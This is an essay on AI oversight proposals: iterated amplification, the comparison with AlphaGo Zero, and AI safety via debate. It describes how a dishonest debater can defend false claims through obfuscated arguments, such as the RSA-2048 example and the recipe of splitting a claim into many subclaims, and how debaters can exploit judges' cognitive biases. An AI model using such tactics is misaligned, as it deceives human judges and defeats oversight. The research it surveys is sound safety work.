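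Christiano also said what he would conclude from the result. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would earn one "bit" of credit, because he had given the event twice the probability. If none did, Christiano would earn about an eighth of a bit, because his 92% for that outcome was only slightly higher than Yudkowsky's 84%. A win would also raise Christiano's probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. But he thought the bet mostly tested one intuition about a field he had never worked in, and provided little evidence about whether progress is continuous where many people are competing.

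In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model reached gold-medal level on that year's International Math Olympiad problems. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei as saying the model worked under the same rules as the human contestants, with two sessions of four and a half hours, no internet and no tools. The terms were somewhat unclear because both men had at one point spoken of the end of 2025. On the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano explained that he had been predicting whether an AI built before the contest could win gold. The market resolved to yes, and a commenter on Christiano's original post reported that Christiano had confirmed it.

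Yudkowsky's forecast was better, but both men had thought the event unlikely. The squared error was 0.846 for Christiano's forecast, 0.706 for Yudkowsky's and 0.774 for the average of the two. The average forecast's error was barely lower than the mean of their individual errors, because their forecasts were close together and wrong in the same direction. They had also waited more than three and a half years for this one result. To avoid such waits, Christiano's procedure relies on a judge who can give many verdicts in an afternoon.

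## The same recursion in the training of AI systems

Even someone who judges quickly tires after a few dozen judgments, and machine learning usually needs thousands or millions. In 2018, Christiano was also working out how to provide these judgments when the questions are too hard for human judges. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of comparing two designs for a city's public transport. An AI system could imitate human planners, but the planners may choose badly. It could also learn from how earlier designs turned out, but each result takes ten years to arrive.

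Their proposal, *iterated amplification*, has two parts. *Amplification* means getting better answers from a limited reasoner by letting it split a question and consult many copies of itself on the parts. *Distillation* means training a fast model to give directly the answers that a slow process produces. It goes like this:

1. A person takes a question, such as which design is better, and asks the model a simpler one, such as which design would cost less.
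2. The model answers. The person asks a few more subquestions and combines the answers into an answer to the original question.
3. A second model learns to imitate the person's part, which is choosing subquestions and combining answers. It can then stand in for the person on many more questions.
4. The first model learns to give the combined answers directly, without splitting anything.
5. The improved model answers the subquestions in the next round.

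At first the model answers at random, so it learns only what the person can work out alone. With the model's help, the person can then answer slightly harder questions, and the model learns to answer those next. If every question splits into three, after five levels the model is imitating a team that answers 3^5 = 243 simple questions. The economist's fifth-round judgement summed up the same number of models.

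Steps 1 and 2 match the part of Christiano's *Argument, intuition, and recursion* where a person splits a question and answers the pieces by intuition. Step 4 matches the later correction of that intuition. This comparison is inferred from the shared structure. Christiano doesn't make it in the post, where he never mentions amplification.

In the post, unlike in amplification, one mind does both jobs, so a person whose intuition improves also gets better at choosing subquestions. In amplification, the way the person combines answers also defines what a good answer is. For public transport, that includes how much money convenience is worth. Christiano and colleagues hope the model will learn these values along with the skill.

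### The comparison with Go

Christiano compared amplification with AlphaGo Zero in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2019), first published in October 2017. He explains that the program learns to predict, from a board position, which move it will eventually choose and who will win. Before each move, it uses these predictions to guide a search of 1,600 steps, which usually improves on its initial choice of move. It then learns to predict the result of the search. Better predictions make the search stronger, which gives the program better results to learn from.

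| | A person using the post's method | Iterated amplification | AlphaGo Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast judgement | Intuition | The model's direct answer | First guess at a move |
| Slow improvement | Working through an argument | A person consulting copies of the model | Search |
| Training | Correcting the intuition | Learning to predict the combined answer | Learning to predict the search |
| Outside check | Usually none | Usually none | Who won the game |

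The last row matters most. Charlie Steiner, a commenter, pointed out that somebody eventually wins a game of Go, even if both players move at random, and this keeps the program's guesses tied to the actual results of games. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero was "better-grounded" than amplification in general, and more likely to be stable.

Yudkowsky (2018), in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, illustrated the problem with an imaginary Go network whose moves improve somewhat as it thinks for longer. A second network learns to predict directly what the first would reach after 100 steps of thought, then after 200 more, and so on. If more thinking stops improving the moves at some point, nothing in the process will show it, because nobody scores the games.

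Christiano accepted that amplification can do no better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He expected people to converge on good enough answers eventually, even if each person has only a short time to think. An argument about takeoff speed depends on the same hope of convergence.

Another difference, which AlexMennen (2018) noted in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor*, is that people often measure a Go program on a single scale, without distinguishing its ability from its alignment. A transport planner, however, can be very capable and still serve the wrong people.

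### What the early experiments tested

Christiano and colleagues ran the 2018 experiments partly because of the worry about stability. They trained models on five toy problems. In one, the model was given a rule for shuffling 64 items and had to predict where a given item would be after up to 63 shuffles. This problem can be split into smaller ones. To find where an item goes in 16 shuffles, the model can find where it goes in 8, and then where an item in that new position would go in 8 more.

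Training was stable, and the models learned all five tasks almost as quickly as models that learned from correct answers, though with about twice the computation per question. Amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the procedure that split the questions, whereas learning from correct answers took tens of millions of examples. Errors built up slightly from level to level, because each answer depended on several answers from the level below.

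The models had more help with these tasks than they would have with a question about the future. A hand-written program replaced the person, so every split was valid, and the simplest questions, such as where one shuffle sends an item, were always answered correctly. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments do not show whether people can split up interesting problems in the real world.

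Ought, a research nonprofit, studied this with human participants. In one kind of experiment, programmers took ten-minute turns on a puzzle, and each later programmer had to rely on notes from the earlier ones. Ought later turned to building Elicit, an AI research assistant. A few years after the 2018 paper, a reader of Christiano's later work on debate asked why interest in amplification seemed to have fallen so much.

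### Whether good parts make a good whole

Amplification might also produce a capable system that nobody would want. Yudkowsky's main objection was that a system made of well-meaning parts need not be well-meaning. He borrowed the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a person who speaks only English follows written rules to produce replies in Chinese. Yudkowsky thought the room as a whole could understand Chinese even though the person didn't, but the person would still have no way to order the dish they wanted in Chinese. Similarly, thousands of decent people who each handle a small part of a plan can't keep it harmless if none of them understands the whole plan.

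Yudkowsky's test case was Hessian-free optimization, a method for training neural networks that requires calculus. If each worker lasted one day, starting with arithmetic and reaching algebra by evening, he could not see how any number of them would invent the method, unless they were blindly carrying out the steps of some larger intelligence. Their good intentions would then have no influence on what that intelligence did.

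Christiano replied that a system goes wrong because something in it is optimizing for the wrong thing. He wanted to start with weak agents that don't do this, combine them without introducing that problem, and repeat. He said he wasn't assuming that good parts make a good whole, and agreed that well-meaning agents could still carry out a harmful optimization together, in which case "we're back to square one". He thought his real disagreement with Yudkowsky was about how far thinking can be split up, and suggested finding simple tasks on which their predictions differed.

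Yudkowsky also thought that imitating a person closely enough to keep their intelligence and good character was a huge thing to ask of an AI, especially as part of such a bureaucracy. Language models have weakened this part of his case, because they imitate people inexactly but still do useful work and mostly give the advice about right and wrong that a sensible person would. Their advice is weaker evidence of how they will behave, since people can say that lying is wrong and then lie.

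Language models know calculus, but they didn't learn it by dividing problems among copies that knew only arithmetic. Their ability is therefore weak evidence about whether a group can understand something that none of its members do, or whether the group would keep its members' good intentions.

### Debate

One way to protect the judge is to reward someone for finding the mistakes. In *AI safety via debate*, published two months after Christiano's post, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two AI systems, which they call Alice and Bob, argue in front of a human judge. Each system learns to maximize its chance of winning.

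In their example, Alice and Bob debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali, which is warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited one takes only two weeks. Alice loses if she has no reply or if she switches to Hawaii.

As in Christiano's procedure for people, the AI debaters follow one line of disagreement until they reach something the judge can settle, and each has to anticipate what the judge will believe. But the people in his procedure learn from each other and then start the argument again, while the AI systems just try to win and learn between debates, through training.

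Counting prime numbers shows how a judge can settle a question by following one line of argument. Suppose Alice says how many primes there are below 2^20, about a million, and how many are in the lower half of that range. If her total is wrong, her count for one of the halves must be wrong, and Bob says which. They then halve that half, and after twenty halvings only one number is left, which the judge checks is prime or not. Irving and colleagues prove that, with perfect play, a judge who can check only simple steps could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes.

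They also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were chosen at random, it identified 59.4% of the digits. Then two other programs took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong digit that it had to name in advance. The honest program won on 88.9% of the images, even though a loss to any of the nine possible lies counted as a defeat. When the liar didn't have to commit to one digit, the honest program won on 74.4%. The liar could choose which pixels to show but could not misreport them, so the judge never saw false evidence.

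Irving and colleagues write that they arrived at debate while trying to understand amplification better, and they describe the two as approximately equivalent.

### Errors that nobody can find

Bob always knows which half is wrong in the prime-counting game, but he might not in a long argument about policy, where small disagreements about the steps could grow into large ones about the conclusion. Christiano answers in the 2018 post that careful probabilistic reasoners who disagree slightly each admit that the other's view is plausible, which seems to rule out most such cases.

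Suppose a conclusion depends on 100 independent steps all being true. Bob thinks each step is 99% likely, so he puts the conclusion at 0.99^100, or 37%. Alice thinks each step is 99.9% likely, which puts the conclusion at 90%. They differ by less than one percentage point on every step. If they both move to the midpoint of 99.45%, they will agree that the conclusion is 58% likely. Christiano's answer therefore does work for people who take such tiny differences seriously.

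They have little reason to, though. By the squared-error measure, each expects to beat the other by only (0.999 − 0.99)² = 0.000081 per verdict, compared with 0.36 in their argument about the roof. The judge can't help much either. If Bob is right, a judge who checks ten steps will still find nothing wrong about 90% of the time.

Barnes and Christiano (2020) describe a deliberate version of this problem in *Debate update*. They had people debate physics questions in front of judges who knew less physics, with some debaters arguing for the wrong answer. They found fixes for several tricks, such as evasion and ambiguous wording, but not for what they called *obfuscated arguments*, in which neither debater can find the faulty step even though both know that the conclusion is wrong.

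One of Barnes and Christiano's examples uses RSA-2048, an enormous number that mathematicians can show is not prime. A dishonest debater picks a large number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but if an opponent could always tell which, they could factor the number. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would fool a judge, because it looks so different from an honest proof, but the tricks in their physics debates did resemble honest arguments.

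They also give a general recipe for defending a false statement F. The defender chooses a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and claims both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false. Each claim can be split again in a similar way, and after ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, of which one is false. An honest opponent can say only that each claim is almost certainly true and that the argument as a whole is wrong.

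An expert may know this from experience. One commenter imagined an expert saying that they had done a lot of physics problems and that this approach felt as if it would get messy. Christiano's post is about this kind of trained intuition, but the intuition doesn't help in a debate if the expert can't explain it to the judge. In the human procedure, Judy can partly make up for this by giving more weight to someone who has predicted her verdicts well before.

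Amplification has the same weakness. A person may split a question into parts that the model can't answer, which leads to a wrong answer that can be impossible to tell from a right one without working through the whole tree of sub-questions.

### Making the prover point to the error

One solution is to have the debaters write out the full argument in a form people can judge. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates of this kind that an honest debater can win with a manageable amount of computation, even against a far more powerful liar. But as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, the written argument can be far too long for an AI system to produce, even when its own reasoning was short.

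In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) went back to following a single path and gave the debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives each a probability. Alice must then pick one of his probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and they continue from there. If Alice has hidden an error that neither of them can find, Bob can give her subclaims low probabilities, and she can't reliably show that any of those probabilities is unreasonable. Bob then wins on average, using an amount of computation comparable to Alice's.

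This makes it easy for Bob to reject true arguments as well. An honest Alice is sure of winning only if her argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't greatly change the probability of the conclusion. The argument with 100 steps is far from stable, since raising the probability of each step by 0.9 points raises that of the conclusion from 37% to 90%. If the conclusion needed only 90 of the 100 steps, it would be practically certain in both cases. When Alice can't find a stable argument for a true claim, the method rejects the claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safe way to fail, and think people should be suspicious of arguments that depend on exact probabilities for vague claims anyway.

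The first version of their main theorem defined stability incorrectly. It used probabilities conditional on other subclaims, while the corrected July 2026 version limits how much each subclaim's overall probability can change.

Their proof also treats human judgement as a reliable source of answers to simple questions. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) describes AI debaters that wrote each turn from two plans. One plan fixed the evidence, the claim to attack and the conclusion, and the other controlled how the debater connected them. A judge who cared only about the evidence would give the same verdict whatever the second plan contained. The paper concludes that cognitive biases undermine debate. Irving and colleagues had worried in 2018 that judges might believe whatever they wanted to hear, and suggested, among other things, taking a majority vote of several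 judges. That would help with mistakes that vary from judge to judge, but not with a bias they all share.
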